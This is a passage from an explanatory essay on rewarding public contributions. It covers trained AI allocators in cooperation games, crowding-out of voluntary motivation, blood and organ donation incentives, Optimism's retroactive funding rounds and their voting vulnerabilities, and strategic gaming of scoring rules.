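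In a second experiment, with 40 groups per rule, the simple rule and the trained allocator both produced more coins than the proportional rule, with no significant difference between the two. The simple rule's results were more equal. The researchers then retrained the allocator on more data and compared it with the simple rule, running 80 groups under each. The retrained allocator produced more coins than the simple rule, but less equally. Players said the simple rule was fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and that they would rather play under it again.

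That preference partly results from the instructions. The researchers told players how the simple rule worked, including that it would share more widely when the field was full. Players under the trained allocator learned only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible. So players may have been rating an explained rule against an unexplained one. The result is still useful for a public fund, which can explain a formula to applicants but would struggle to explain a neural network.

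In a final experiment, groups played three games in a row under either the retrained allocator or the proportional rule, and the researchers told the proportional groups about the 29 per cent figure. The number of coins rose from the first game to the third under the allocator and fell under the proportional rule, so the gains did not come from novelty.

### Letting the players choose the rule

An earlier DeepMind study, *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), trained an allocator to be popular. Groups of four put coins into a project that multiplied them by 1.6, and an allocator divided the proceeds. One player received 10 coins a round, and the other three received the same amount as one another, as little as 2 in some groups. This raises the question, which the flower game avoids, of whether a contribution is the amount someone gives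 or the share of their means.

If the richer player gives 5 of their 10 coins and the three others each give both of their coins, the project turns the combined 11 coins into 17.6.

| Rule | Richer player receives | Each poorer player receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins given | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| In proportion to share of means given | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The rule in the last row will appeal to people who think contribution means effort, but it gives the richer player 2.5 coins for contributing 5. Richer players did not learn to give more under this rule, although poorer ones did. This left less money for everyone.

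The trained allocator followed nearly the same rule as the last row, except that it paid almost nothing to anyone who gave less than about half of what they had. Players tried two rules for ten rounds each and then voted on which to play again. The allocator won 66.2 per cent of votes against equal shares, 60.8 per cent against payment by coins given, and 54.5 per cent against payment by the share of their means that players gave. When the gap between rich and poor was widest, it won 47.4 per cent against payment by share of means, which was not reliably different from an even split.

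The researchers also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the proceeds, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. A further 244 people played under both kinds of referee, and 62.4 per cent voted for the AI. The human referees responded less to what players had given, and paid too little to poorer players who gave generously. They also had far less practice than the AI. Players did not know which referee was human, and Koster and colleagues accept that knowing might have changed their votes.

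The researchers also trained an allocator on simulated players who cared only about their own returns, which in effect tested whether a majority would vote to take as much as possible from the one rich player. This allocator paid mostly the three poorer players, the rich one soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up worse off. When players compared the two AI allocators, 57.2 per cent preferred the one trained on human behaviour. The poor majority in this game had a reason to keep the rich player contributing, because they needed the money. That reason would not protect a minority with little to contribute.

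### Beyond groups of four

Most people belong to many overlapping groups, and some belong to far more than others. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) simulated 50 people in a network, each with a pot shared with their neighbours. The simulated people tended to copy neighbours who were doing better, and anyone whose resources fell below a minimum could not cooperate.

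Equal shares drove cooperation almost to zero, while proportional shares kept it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.65. On a network with a few very well-connected people, a trained allocator brought cooperation close to 100 per cent with a Gini of about 0.3. The researchers had trained it on games of 200 steps, and when they ran it for 20,000 steps on new networks, its performance declined on some of them. A simpler rule that they had extracted from it continued to perform well on all of them. This rule lets people with few connections keep more of their own pots, divides the pots of people with a moderate number of connections mostly by contribution, and spreads the pots of the best-connected people more evenly when those pots are large.

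This is weaker support for DeepMind's results than it looks, because training succeeded in seven of eight runs when the allocator began by imitating a set of rules that included DeepMind's simple rule, and in none of eight when the set left that rule out. The allocators in the two studies also behave differently when resources are low. DeepMind's rule is strictest when the field is low. On networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the network allocator gave equal sharing a weight of about 0.4 in the poorest groups and less than 0.05 in the next poorest. The simulation had no human players, so it cannot show which approach real people in a poor group would respond to.

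### What short games with known stakes leave out

In the flower game, the computer records exactly what each player returns, and nobody can fake a contribution, register twice or lobby for a different rule. Players also know that a returned flower grows by 40 per cent. Outside the game, someone deciding whether to maintain free software or visit a neighbour has only a vague idea of what the work will be worth to others, and even less idea of what an allocator will pay for it.

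The stakes were tiny, since the whole field was worth £1.60. The players were online workers in Britain and the United States, who spent 15 to 35 minutes on the game. The researchers excluded about one game in ten because a player dropped out. That is reasonable in a laboratory, but in real life people whom an allocator shuts out may leave for good, and a generous offer five rounds later would not reach them.

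*Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this research by a partly overlapping team, describes further problems. A determined participant could learn to disrupt a rule that works well on ordinary players. People who know their behaviour will train the next allocator could change how they act to influence it. Virtual players that imitate past behaviour can also fail to capture a whole group's shift from one habit to another. The review stresses that AI-designed social and economic rules are not ready for use in the real world.

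Half an hour is also too short for enthusiasm to wear off. William & Mary's *New study shows how and why cooperation declines over time* describes field evidence that cooperation depends on people's changing motivation as well as incentives. The researchers suggest institutions could use occasional "resets" and help people form habits.

The most important thing the games leave out is probably people's motivation to contribute without pay. The players came to earn money, so paying them could not weaken any desire to help. But many of the contributions an allocator might reward are things people already do for free.

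### How a reward can make people give less

Economists call the loss of existing motivation "crowding out". Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, explain it without assuming that people dislike money. In their model, people do good deeds partly because they care, partly for any payment, and partly for what the deed tells others, or themselves, about what kind of person they are. Someone choosing how much to do, a, for a payment of y per unit, maximises

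(v_a + v_y × y) × a − C(a) + x × [γ_a × E(v_a) − γ_y × E(v_y)]

Here v_a and v_y are how much the person cares about the cause and about money, and C(a) is the cost of the effort. The part in square brackets is reputation. E(v_a) and E(v_y) are what observers conclude about the person's generosity and greed after seeing the deed and the payment. The two γ terms are how much the person wants to look generous and not greedy, and x is how visible the deed is. Raising y increases the payment for the deed, but it also makes observers less sure why the person did it.

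A simplified example shows how the second effect can outweigh the first. Suppose 100 people could each visit an elderly neighbour every morning, and each regards the trouble as a $10 cost. Forty of them care about the neighbour and get satisfaction worth $4 from a visit. All 100 value being known for certain to be kind at $8. Without payment, the forty visit because satisfaction and reputation together are worth $12 to them. The other sixty would gain only the $8 reputation, so they stay at home, and anyone who visits must therefore be kind.

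Now the council pays for visits. The payment is worth only $1 to the forty, but $11 to thirty of the others, who need the money and start visiting. Only 40 of the 70 visitors are now kind, so a visit earns 57 per cent of the reputation it did before, worth about $4.60. The forty get $4 + $1 + $4.60 = $9.60, which is less than $10, so some of them stop. Visitors then look even less kind on average, so more of the forty stop, until only the thirty are left and the number of visitors has fallen from 40 to 30.

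A large enough payment solves the problem. If it were worth $6 to the forty, they would visit whatever anyone thought of them, and at least 70 people would go. A small reward is therefore riskier than a large one or none. Publicity has mixed effects. Bénabou and Tirole cite evidence that people give more when others are watching, but they also find that disclosing one's generosity can backfire. An allocator that publishes scores and pays by them makes a deed more visible and its motive more doubtful.

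### Paying for blood

Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in *The Gift Relationship* (1970) that paying for blood might reduce the number of donors. Mellström and Johannesson tested this in Sweden in *Crowding Out in Blood Donation* (2005). They offered people the chance to become donors without payment, for 50 kronor (about $7), or for 50 kronor that they could keep or give to charity.

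Among women, 52 per cent agreed without payment and 30 per cent with it. The option to give the payment to charity brought the figure back to 53 per cent, as one would expect if payment had made donors look motivated by money, since giving it away shows that they are not. Among men, the three offers made no significant difference. The basic model does not predict that only women would react, and the trial had fewer than 300 subjects, so the difference between the sexes may not be reliable.

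VoxEU's *Blood money doesn't pay* argues from survey data across Europe that paying for blood can crowd out voluntary donation. People in the survey who favoured payment were less likely to be donors. This is weak evidence, since people who do not give blood may favour payment because it would persuade them to start.

The trials that found a rise are much larger. Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim ran a trial with the American Red Cross involving nearly 100,000 people, and offered some of them gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15 for donating blood. The offers increased donations, and the more valuable cards increased them more. In Switzerland, Lorenz Goette and Alois Stutzer ran a trial with more than 10,000 previous donors. Offering a lottery ticket raised donations, especially among less motivated donors, while offering a free cholesterol test made no clear difference. Lacetera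 and colleagues reviewed the field evidence in 2013 and found that 18 of 19 rewards had increased donations.

Modest rewards usually seem to increase blood donations, and the Swedish result looks like an exception that needs particular conditions. The Red Cross trial did find crowding out in one case. According to Marginal Revolution's *Rewarding Altruism* (2011), donors who got a surprise gift card after giving blood were less likely to donate again. Retroactive funding could have the same effect on people who worked without expecting money. A fund could reduce the risk by announcing in advance that it will reward past work.

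Lacetera and colleagues also studied nearly 14,000 Red Cross blood drives. Rewards brought in more donors, but a substantial part of the increase came from people who would otherwise have gone to a nearby drive with no reward. This made the drives with gift cards look more successful than they were. An allocator that pays for recorded contributions could overestimate its effect in the same way, on a larger scale. If people gave up unrecorded contributions to make time for recorded ones, its data would include the increase but not the loss.

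Titmuss also feared that payment would lower the quality of blood. The Red Cross trial found no sign of this, but blood is unusually easy to check. Blood services test every donation, whereas a fund that pays for mentoring or community work has no comparable test.

### Priority for organ donors

Rewards can be in kind instead of money. A law Israel passed in 2008 gives registered organ donors, and the close relatives of people who have donated, priority if they need a transplant, which could save their lives.

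The economists Judd Kessler and Alvin Roth noticed that the Israeli donor card let signers tick a box asking for a clergyman to approve the donation after their death. A person who expected the clergyman to refuse could gain priority for a transplant with almost no chance of donating. In *Loopholes undermine donation* (2014), Kessler and Roth tested the effect of such a loophole in a laboratory game in which players held units that stood for organs, could lose them at random, and paid a cost for being donors. A priority rule without a loophole increased donation. When the researchers added a way to register for priority without donating, most players used it, and the whole increase disappeared. When players could also see how many others were using the loophole, donation fell below the level with no priority rule.

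The last result matters for any allocator that publishes its scores. When honest players saw the reward going to cheaters who had given nothing, they withheld their own donations.

The law seems to have worked better than the game would suggest. Roth, Kessler, the heart surgeon Jacob Lavee and other researchers later compared all requests for deceased donation in Israel before and after the public learned of the rule. Families agreed to 45 per cent of requests from 1998 to 2010 and 55 per cent from 2011 to 2015. Most of the increase came from families of people who had never registered. These families may have wanted the priority that relatives receive, which has no clergyman's box attached, or the publicity campaign may have changed their minds. A comparison of two periods cannot separate these explanations.

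### Where rewards are likely to help

The blood studies suggest that rewards help most with people who would not otherwise have acted, and are riskiest for people who already do the work for its own sake. For example, a volunteer who maintains software for hospitals may want to do more but have to take paid work instead. Paying the volunteer would free up time, so it could increase their contribution even if it didn't increase their motivation. A neighbour who visits three elderly people already has the time, so a small payment per visit would help little and could make the visits look like a job.

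The size of the reward also matters, as does the chance to refuse it. In the Swedish study, letting people give the payment to charity cost no more than the payment itself and undid the drop among women. A fund could easily copy this by letting recipients pass their award on to someone else, and those who need the money could keep it.

Proportional rewards need a way to readmit people who score zero. Karl learned nothing from being excluded, because he had no flowers to contribute and so could not show that he had changed. DeepMind's trained allocator kept more people in the game by making exclusion short, and the simple rule kept more people in by readmitting everyone once the field was full. Real funds rarely have anything like a full field to trigger readmission, so they would have to decide in advance when an excluded person may return and how much that person would then receive.

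### More cooperation and less welfare

All of this assumes that more contribution is better, which isn't true when contribution uses up more than it produces. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) models a population of 50 players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, so each act of cooperation adds 1 to the total. An institution can reward cooperators or punish defectors, and the model subtracts what it spends from the population's total payoff.

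In the model, rewards and punishments of the same size and efficiency produced the same amount of cooperation. But rewards left the population better off over a much wider range of conditions, because a reward transfers money while a punishment destroys it. The effect of a punishment had to be more than twice its cost before it did any net good. When players could reward or punish one another directly, punishment usually produced more cooperation and reward usually produced more welfare.

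Larger rewards were not always better either. An institution that loses 30 per cent of its budget to administration has to spend 1.71 to deliver a reward of 1.2. It wastes 0.51, and the cooperation is worth 1, so the net gain is 0.49. If it raises the reward above about 2.3, it wastes more than the cooperation is worth, even if everyone cooperates. In the model, welfare peaked at a reward of about 1.2, when only about half the population was cooperating.

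These results come from simulated players in a very simple game, so the exact numbers would not carry over to a real fund, but waste would make rewards less worthwhile there too. AI judges could reduce that waste by cutting the cost of assessment, as the Stanford team's $200 review did. But the time applicants spend on their applications and the money that goes to people who game the score are also waste, and a fund that reports only how many contributions it attracted will miss both.

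## What happened when Optimism paid for past contributions?

Optimism is a blockchain network built on Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. It depends on free software that other people write, and between 2021 and 2025 it paid many of them for work they had already finished, changing the rules almost every time. It used far more money than DeepMind's games did, and nobody could count the contributions exactly, as a computer did in those games.

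### Why pay afterwards?

Ordinary grant funds have to guess which proposals will succeed. Buterin and Optimism proposed paying for projects that had already proved useful, because "it's easier to agree on what was useful than what will be useful". Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* describes the design, in which a body called the "Results Oracle" commits to rewarding projects that turn out to be valuable. It has to commit in advance because the reward arrives too late to help build the project that earns it. The prospect of a reward can still persuade other programmers to start new projects.

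Programmers need money to live on before a reward for past work arrives. In the original idea, the oracle could pay by buying a project's tokens. Investors who had bought the tokens early would profit, which would give them a reason to fund promising work before its results were known. Optimism's rounds paid the projects directly instead, so a builder without savings still had to find money elsewhere.

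Optimism set aside about 859 million of its OP tokens, 20 per cent of the original supply. Voters called badgeholders decided who received them. Optimism's community selected the badgeholders and gave each an equal vote, so one person could not easily pose as several.

### Five rounds, five sets of rules

In the first round, in 2021, 22 voters divided $1 million among 58 projects. The organisers used quadratic voting, which adds up the square roots of the votes that each voter gives a project. A voter who puts 100 votes on one project adds 10 to its total, while four voters who put 25 votes each on it together add 20. This favours projects with broad support over those with a few strong supporters.

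Optimism ran two much larger rounds in 2023. The first three rounds gave out about 40 million OP, worth roughly $158 million in March 2024, according to COINTURK NEWS (2024). The fullest account of how the rounds went is *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, which covers Rounds 2 to 5. It is by Open Source Observer (OSO), a group that measures the use of open-source software and has worked on the programme since the second round.

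| Round | What each voter judged | Projects | How votes became money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Projects | 58 | Sum of square roots |
| 2 (2023) | Projects | About 200 | Mean |
| 3 (2023) | Projects | Over 600 | Median, with at least 17 votes |
| 4 (2024) | Measures of use | Over 200 | Median, with upper and lower limits |
| 5 (2024) | Projects in one category | 20 to 30 per voter | Median |

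In Round 2, voters had to decide an amount for each of about 200 projects with hardly any tools, and some shared spreadsheets of their favourites. Round 3 let anyone apply, and over 600 projects were accepted. A voter who spent ten minutes on each would have needed 100 hours. Voters told the organisers that they felt overwhelmed and could not tell weak projects from good ones that nobody had heard of, so the round became a popularity contest. Projects close to the minimum of 17 votes campaigned to reach it. Although the voters had set the amounts themselves, most thought that projects running on the blockchain itself had received too little.

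Round 4 covered only those projects, and voters assigned weights to measures of use instead of judging individual projects. Suppose a voter put 60 per cent of the weight on a project's users and 40 per cent on the fees it generated. A project with 5 per cent of all users and 10 per cent of all fees would get 7 per cent of the money on that ballot. Voters found this much easier than judging projects. A few projects took most of the money, and voters generally thought the top ones had earned it. But the measures didn't capture quality or momentum, and they worked badly for the newest kinds of app. The organisers also offered a bonus for open-source code, but the bonus proved too complicated to apply consistently.

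Round 5 went back to rewarding projects, this time for work on the OP Stack, the software behind Optimism and related blockchains. The organisers grouped voters by expertise and gave each one 20 to 30 projects to read. Experts and non-experts chose quite differently, and about 80 per cent of survey respondents preferred the experts' choices. One reader of OSO's review objected that the organisers had discouraged the two groups from talking to each other. If so, the comparison shows only how people vote without advice, and non-experts might have chosen better after talking to experts.

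The money in Round 5 was spread very evenly, which gave teams a reason to split their work into smaller projects. Carl Cervone, OSO's co-founder, recalled in the same discussion that many voters gave 1 or 2 per cent to anyone who had done something useful, and that few were willing to give any project more than 10 per cent. He put the resulting median for a large project at perhaps 3 to 5 per cent. If its team had entered five smaller projects at 1 or 2 per cent each, it would have collected 5 to 10 per cent.

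OSO concluded that people are good at judging which of two projects is more valuable but bad at judging how much more. The same was true of Deep Funding's jurors. When another reader asked what evidence supported the lessons, Cervone did not have the raw survey results and pointed to screenshots, notes and forum threads. The review is therefore a well-informed insider's interpretation rather than a measured result.

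### Two ways to distort a vote

In *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) at Stanford worked out how voters could manipulate these rules, beginning with quadratic voting. The Optimism Foundation, which runs much of the programme, partly funded the research.

Suppose Ada wants money for a mapping tool and Ben wants it for a wallet app, and each has 100 votes. If each votes only for their own favourite, each project scores √100 = 10. If they agree to put 50 votes each on both projects, each project scores √50 + √50 = 14.1. Both scores rise by a factor of √2 although neither voter has used any extra votes, and the added money comes out of other projects' shares. The gain grows with the size of the group, so ten voters who split their votes evenly across one another's favourites multiply each project's score by √10, or about 3.2.

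The deal depends on trust. If Ada keeps her side but Ben breaks his by putting all 100 votes on the wallet, the wallet scores 17.1 and the mapping tool 7.1. Ben has a reason to keep the deal if he will need Ada again in the next round, so Yu and colleagues suggest changing the voters regularly. That would make it harder to find people who understood the projects, which the programme already struggled to do.

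The other weakness appears when the organisers take the mean or median of only the ballots that give a project a nonzero amount. An opponent can then hurt the project by giving it a tiny amount instead of nothing. If ten voters each give a project 1,000 OP, for example, opponents can lower its mean by giving it 1 OP each. Yu and colleagues call these near-zero ballots phantom votes.

| Phantom votes of 1 OP | Mean | Median |
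|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 9 | 527 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 501 | 501 |
| 11 | 477 | 1 |

Adding k phantom votes to n real ones multiplies the mean by about n/(n + k). For example, adding five phantom votes to ten real ones reduces the mean to 10/15, or two thirds, of its original value. If the ten real votes are equal, the median stays the same with up to nine opponents voting zero, but falls to zero with eleven.

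Counting every ballot, including blank ones, solves the problem for the mean. If ten of 100 voters give a project 1,000 each, the mean is 100, and five phantom votes raise it only to 100.05. This does not work for the median, because most voters give most projects nothing, so nearly every median would be zero.

Round 3 used the median of the non-zero ballots, so it was open to this attack in principle. But it also required at least 17 votes, so the project in the table would have received nothing with only its ten supporters voting. Seven opponents casting phantom votes would have brought it up to the minimum and left its median at 1,000.

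Yu and colleagues also simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, scoring each rule by how far an attack moved the money. When projects colluded, quadratic voting scored about 0.25, while the mean and median both scored over 9,000. The order may be right, but the size of the gap is hard to trust because the simulated supporters behaved differently under each rule. Under quadratic voting, they only split their votes between the colluding projects, whereas under the other two rules they gave those projects almost everything they could. The simulated mean also counted every voter, and the researchers' proof shows that phantom votes achieve nothing in that case.

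### A rule that makes exaggeration pointless

A voter acting alone can also manipulate the result by overstating what they want. Briman, Talmon and colleagues (2025), in *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding*, looked for a rule that would prevent this. Suppose Ada, Ben and a third voter, Cleo, are dividing 100 tokens among three projects.

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
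|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's ballot | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Ben's ballot | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Cleo's ballot | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Median | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Median, scaled down to 100 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| Briman and colleagues' preferred rule | 35 | 30 | 35 |

The medians add up to 120, so a fund with 100 tokens has to scale them down, and Ben can take advantage of that. He really wants 50, 10 and 40, but if he reports 60, 0 and 40, the scaled result moves to 46, 23 and 31, which is closer overall to what he wants.

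Briman and colleagues recommend a rule called majoritarian moving phantoms. The phantoms are artificial ballots that the organisers add, and are unrelated to the hostile votes in the Stanford study. They all start at zero, and the organisers raise them one after another until the medians add up to exactly the budget. With these three voters, the rule caps every project at 35. Ben's exaggeration changes nothing, because he was already above the cap on Project 1, and the median on Project 2 stays at 30. Briman and colleagues cite a proof that, under this rule, no voter can bring the result closer to their real preferences by misreporting them.

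The rule has a serious drawback: it can leave a minority's choice with nothing. If two of three voters give everything to one project and the third gives everything to another, the first project takes the whole budget, while a proportional rule would give the second project a third of it. In simulations using the scale of Round 4 (108 voters, 229 projects and 8 million OP), the rule was harder to manipulate than Optimism's earlier rules. It was often not significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the median rules of Rounds 3 and 4 on inequality or closeness to the truth, and the quadratic and mean rules came closer to the truth.

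The "truth" in these simulations was also a simulated ballot. The researchers generated one shared opinion, mixed it half and half with a random opinion for each voter, and checked how well each rule recovered the shared opinion. A rule can recover it perfectly and still pay the wrong projects if the shared opinion is mistaken. The study also leaves out deals voters make before the ballot, such as the one between Ada and Ben.

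### Voting on algorithms instead of projects

In 2025 Optimism stopped asking people to judge projects. Instead, badgeholders voted on "evaluation algorithms", formulas that would score every project and divide the money. The programme, now called Season 7, had a budget of 16 million OP, split equally between apps that run on the network and tools for building them. OSO wrote the algorithms with the Optimism Foundation. Cervone's *Unpacking the evaluation algorithms behind Optimism's latest funding round* (2025) explains what the algorithms counted.

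For the 187 apps, the algorithms used the number of transactions, the fees users paid to the network, the value of deposits in the app and the number of active users. They used three versions of each measure. Adoption was the current month's figure, growth was the increase since the previous month, and retention was the lower of the two months' figures. Here is how that works for transactions, with three invented apps.

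| | January | February | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Exchange | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Wallet | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |
| Game's share of the money | | | 40% | 100% | 25% |

The game would get all the money if the fund paid purely by growth, but the least if it paid purely by retention. The wallet does as well on retention as the exchange, even though it has lost half its transactions and the exchange has lost none. The real algorithms blended the three views, so they differed less than these pure versions would. Superscale favoured adoption, Acceleratooor favoured growth, and Goldilocks, the winner, favoured retention.

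For the 151 applicants who made tools, the algorithms built a network linking apps, developers and tools. A method called EigenTrust then passed credit along the links, so a tool gained more if an important app used it than if an obscure one did. The winning algorithm, Arcturus, favoured tools that many other projects depended on. Bellatrix would have favoured recent and fast-growing tools, and Canopus would have favoured collaboration between developers and spread the money more evenly.

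Optimism paid projects every month for six months, starting with work from February 2025, and each project's score determined its share of the money. The badgeholders did not choose the scoring algorithms until March, so nobody could have gamed them in advance or used them to guide their work in February.

Optimism thought the scoring had gone fairly well. Its *Evolution of Retro Funding in Season 8* reports that builders strongly preferred regular monthly payments to large occasional ones, and that some found the data more credible than voters' opinions. It also acknowledges that measuring the quality of network activity, rather than the amount, remains unsolved. A reader asked whether there would still be room for design, storytelling and teaching, which a dependency graph also misses.

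### The argument moves to the algorithm

Badgeholders said they had trouble understanding the trade-offs between the algorithms, and many reported voting for the one under which their favourite projects did best. This brought back the popularity contest that the algorithms were supposed to end. Frequent changes to the formulas also unsettled builders, because a revision could cut their income even if their work stayed the same.

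An AI allocator would probably have the same problem if its members voted on which model to use. Optimism's voters struggled with algorithms that were open formulas anyone could read, and they would probably find neural networks even harder. Showing voters how each model would pay real projects makes the choice easier to understand, but it also shows them which model pays their friends. If the organisers hide those results, voters face the same abstract choice that the badgeholders could not follow.

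Better data would not have settled the choice either, because people can agree on every figure and still disagree about which contributions matter more. Someone who prefers Goldilocks to Acceleratooor thinks keeping users is a bigger contribution than winning new ones. When Optimism voted on projects, this disagreement was spread over hundreds of small decisions. The algorithm vote turned it into one decision that affected everyone's payment.

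For Season 8, in the second half of 2025, Optimism stopped asking citizens to choose. OSO would maintain the algorithms, with oversight from the Optimism Foundation, and citizens could hold the programme to account by voting on its scope and budget. This put OSO in charge of the metrics-based approach it had recommended. Optimism hoped that other organisations would eventually offer competing algorithms.

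By July 2025 the citizens had little power left and could only veto the budget for apps. Optimism Foundation's *S8 Retro Funding Mission* (2025) records that 137 individual users, 13.7 per cent of that group, voted against it. Users, apps and blockchains each counted for a third of the vote, and no apps or blockchains objected, so the opposition came to 4.57 per cent and the budget passed.

### No agreed measure of success

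After five rounds, OSO wrote that it did not yet have the data to show that retroactive funding produced better outcomes than the alternatives. This is hard to show because it requires knowing what builders would have done without the fund. One way to find out would be to promise rewards for some randomly chosen kinds of software and compare them with the rest.

On 7 July 2025 the Budget Board, a group that advises Optimism on spending, proposed 87 million OP for Retro Funding over the next year. It scored the programme 0 for effectiveness, on a scale from −2 to +2, because Season 7 was still under way and cause and effect were hard to prove. A week later it proposed 20 million for one season. The final version of the *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8* allowed at most 5 million, 69 per cent less than Season 7.

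GFX Labs, a company that votes in Optimism's other chamber, had objected strongly to the first figure of 87 million OP, which it valued at $47 million. It complained of years of "whack-a-mole" with projects that exploited the programme. It wanted the proposal to show that retroactive funding was worth more to Optimism than destroying the tokens, which would support the price of the rest. That test is reasonable for a company but harsh for public goods, since most of the benefit of free software goes to people who never hold the token. The Budget Board had no figure for the benefit to Optimism or to the wider public.

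Measuring outcomes is a problem beyond Optimism too. Ethereum funds have given out more than $150 million in various ways, and after six years it is still one of the unsolved problems listed in *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, by dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues.

### The pause

On 8 January 2026 Optimism announced that the programme would not run for at least 12 months. Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) explains that Optimism was shifting its focus to scale and business customers, and that coordinating many separate teams had been inefficient. Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) says the Foundation would propose no retroactive funding in Season 9 or Season 10 and would end its other experiments with letting the community hand out grants. About 775 million OP was left in the reserve, so Optimism had used only around a tenth of what it set aside. The Foundation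 planned to ask voters to approve other uses for some or all of the rest.

The pause is weak evidence against paying for past work, because Optimism changed its whole business strategy at the same time. It does suggest that after four years the programme's results were not strong enough to keep it running when money got tighter.

The programme does not appear to have resumed. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook*, which covers the year to April 2026, lists the pause as one reason new spending fell by about a third. In August 2026 voters approved moving a different reserve of 546.9 million OP, meant for giving tokens to users, into a fund that Optimism's Foundation controls and can spend on winning business partners. The 12 months run until January 2027.

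During the budget debate of July 2025, one contributor argued against skipping payments for even one season, because builders had only just come to rely on them and momentum would be hard to regain. Retroactive funding works only if people believe that the money will come. Anyone who wrote free software in early 2026 hoping for a reward from Optimism has so far received nothing for it, and builders will probably be more skeptical of the next fund that makes such a promise.

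## How do people and AI agents game the score?

GFX Labs accused Optimism of playing "whack-a-mole" for years with projects that exploited its programme. Any system that pays by score invites this, because raising a score and making a contribution are different activities, and more people will choose the easier one. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, and it arises whenever people know how a judge sorts them and can change what the judge sees.

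### The price of a point

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their recorded characteristics. The Contestant reads the rule and changes those characteristics only if acceptance is worth more than the money or effort required. The Jury wants to accept the people who qualified before any changes were made. For example, children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might count a family's books when it admits pupils. Parents who learned of this could buy books that nobody reads.

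All the changes in this game are for show, but someone who wants a reward for contributing to society can also do real work, and can compare the effort each option takes. Suppose a fund pays 100 for ten points. Real work takes time and effort worth 8 a point, while making ordinary work look impressive takes 6 a point. Once AI starts writing the evidence, the 6 falls to 0.5.

| Way of earning ten points | Cost | Profit if the fund pays 100 | Profit if the fund pays 50 |
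|---|---|---|---|
| Real work | 80 | 20 | −30 |
| Appearance, by hand | 60 | 40 | −10 |
| Appearance, written by AI | 5 | 95 | 45 |

Even before AI, faking contributions earned more than real work, but the gap was small enough for satisfaction from the work to make up the difference. Someone who gets satisfaction worth 3 from each point of real work would gain 50 from doing it and 40 from faking. Once AI writes the evidence, real work comes out ahead only if the satisfaction is worth more than 7.5 a point, which is nearly the whole cost of the work.

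Cutting rewards to discourage cheats makes the problem worse. At a reward of 50, real work loses money while AI-written evidence still brings in 45, so the fund will lose its honest contributors first. Checking claims works better but gets harder as faking gets cheaper. If the fund pays nothing to people it catches, it has to catch one faker in five to make faking no more profitable than real work at the old price of 60 (100 × 0.8 − 60 = 20). At the AI price of 5, it has to catch three in four (100 × 0.25 − 5 = 20).

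### Raising the bar

Hardt and colleagues propose working out how many points would be worth faking and raising the bar by that amount. Suppose the fund wants to give 100 to everyone whose contribution is worth at least 50 points, and applicants can buy extra points for 6 each. Nobody will buy more than 16, because 17 would cost 102. The fund therefore sets the bar at 66, which only people with at least 50 real points can reach for less than 100.

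The fund has now picked exactly the right people, but someone with 50 real points has to spend 96 of their 100 on appearances to prove they qualify. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) uses the term "social burden" for the average amount that qualified people must spend to get the right result.

When AI lets applicants buy points for 0.5 each, they can afford 199 extra points, so the bar rises to 249. The bar still works if everyone pays the same price, but small differences in price can now decide who passes. Someone who pays 0.4 a point can reach 249 with no contribution at all, for 99.6. Someone with 80 real points who pays 0.6 would need to spend 101.4, so they give up. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) makes a similar point about the SAT, the American university admissions test, where access to coaching tends to vary with income and race.

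Hardt and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find a nearly ideal rule when the cost of a change can be split into a value for the starting point and a value for the end point, as with buying books. The problem is NP-hard for costs in general, so no known efficient method always solves it. In tests on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their approach beat a standard spam detector even when spammers gamed the system only slightly and the researchers' estimate of the cost was only roughly right.

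### When a score draws out real work

Studying for an exam is also a deliberate way to raise a score, but an acceptable one. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) distinguish effort the judge wants from effort the judge doesn't. They ask when a scoring rule can encourage only the first kind if the judge sees the results but not the effort itself.

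Their example is a teacher who grades a test and homework. In a simplified version, an hour of studying adds 2 marks to each. An hour spent preparing to cheat on the test adds 3 marks to the test, and an hour spent copying homework adds 3 marks to the homework. If only the test counts, the student gains more by cheating. If both count equally, an hour of studying adds 4 marks in total and either kind of cheating adds 3, so the student studies, even though cheating raises each individual mark faster.

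A weighting can make the student study only if it takes more than an hour of cheating to earn the same marks as an hour of studying. Here it takes 40 minutes on each of the two pieces of work, or 80 minutes in all, so studying is the better use of time. If AI lets the student gain 10 marks per hour of cheating, matching an hour of studying takes only 12 minutes on each piece. The student can spend the other 36 minutes gaining more marks, so no weighting will make them study.

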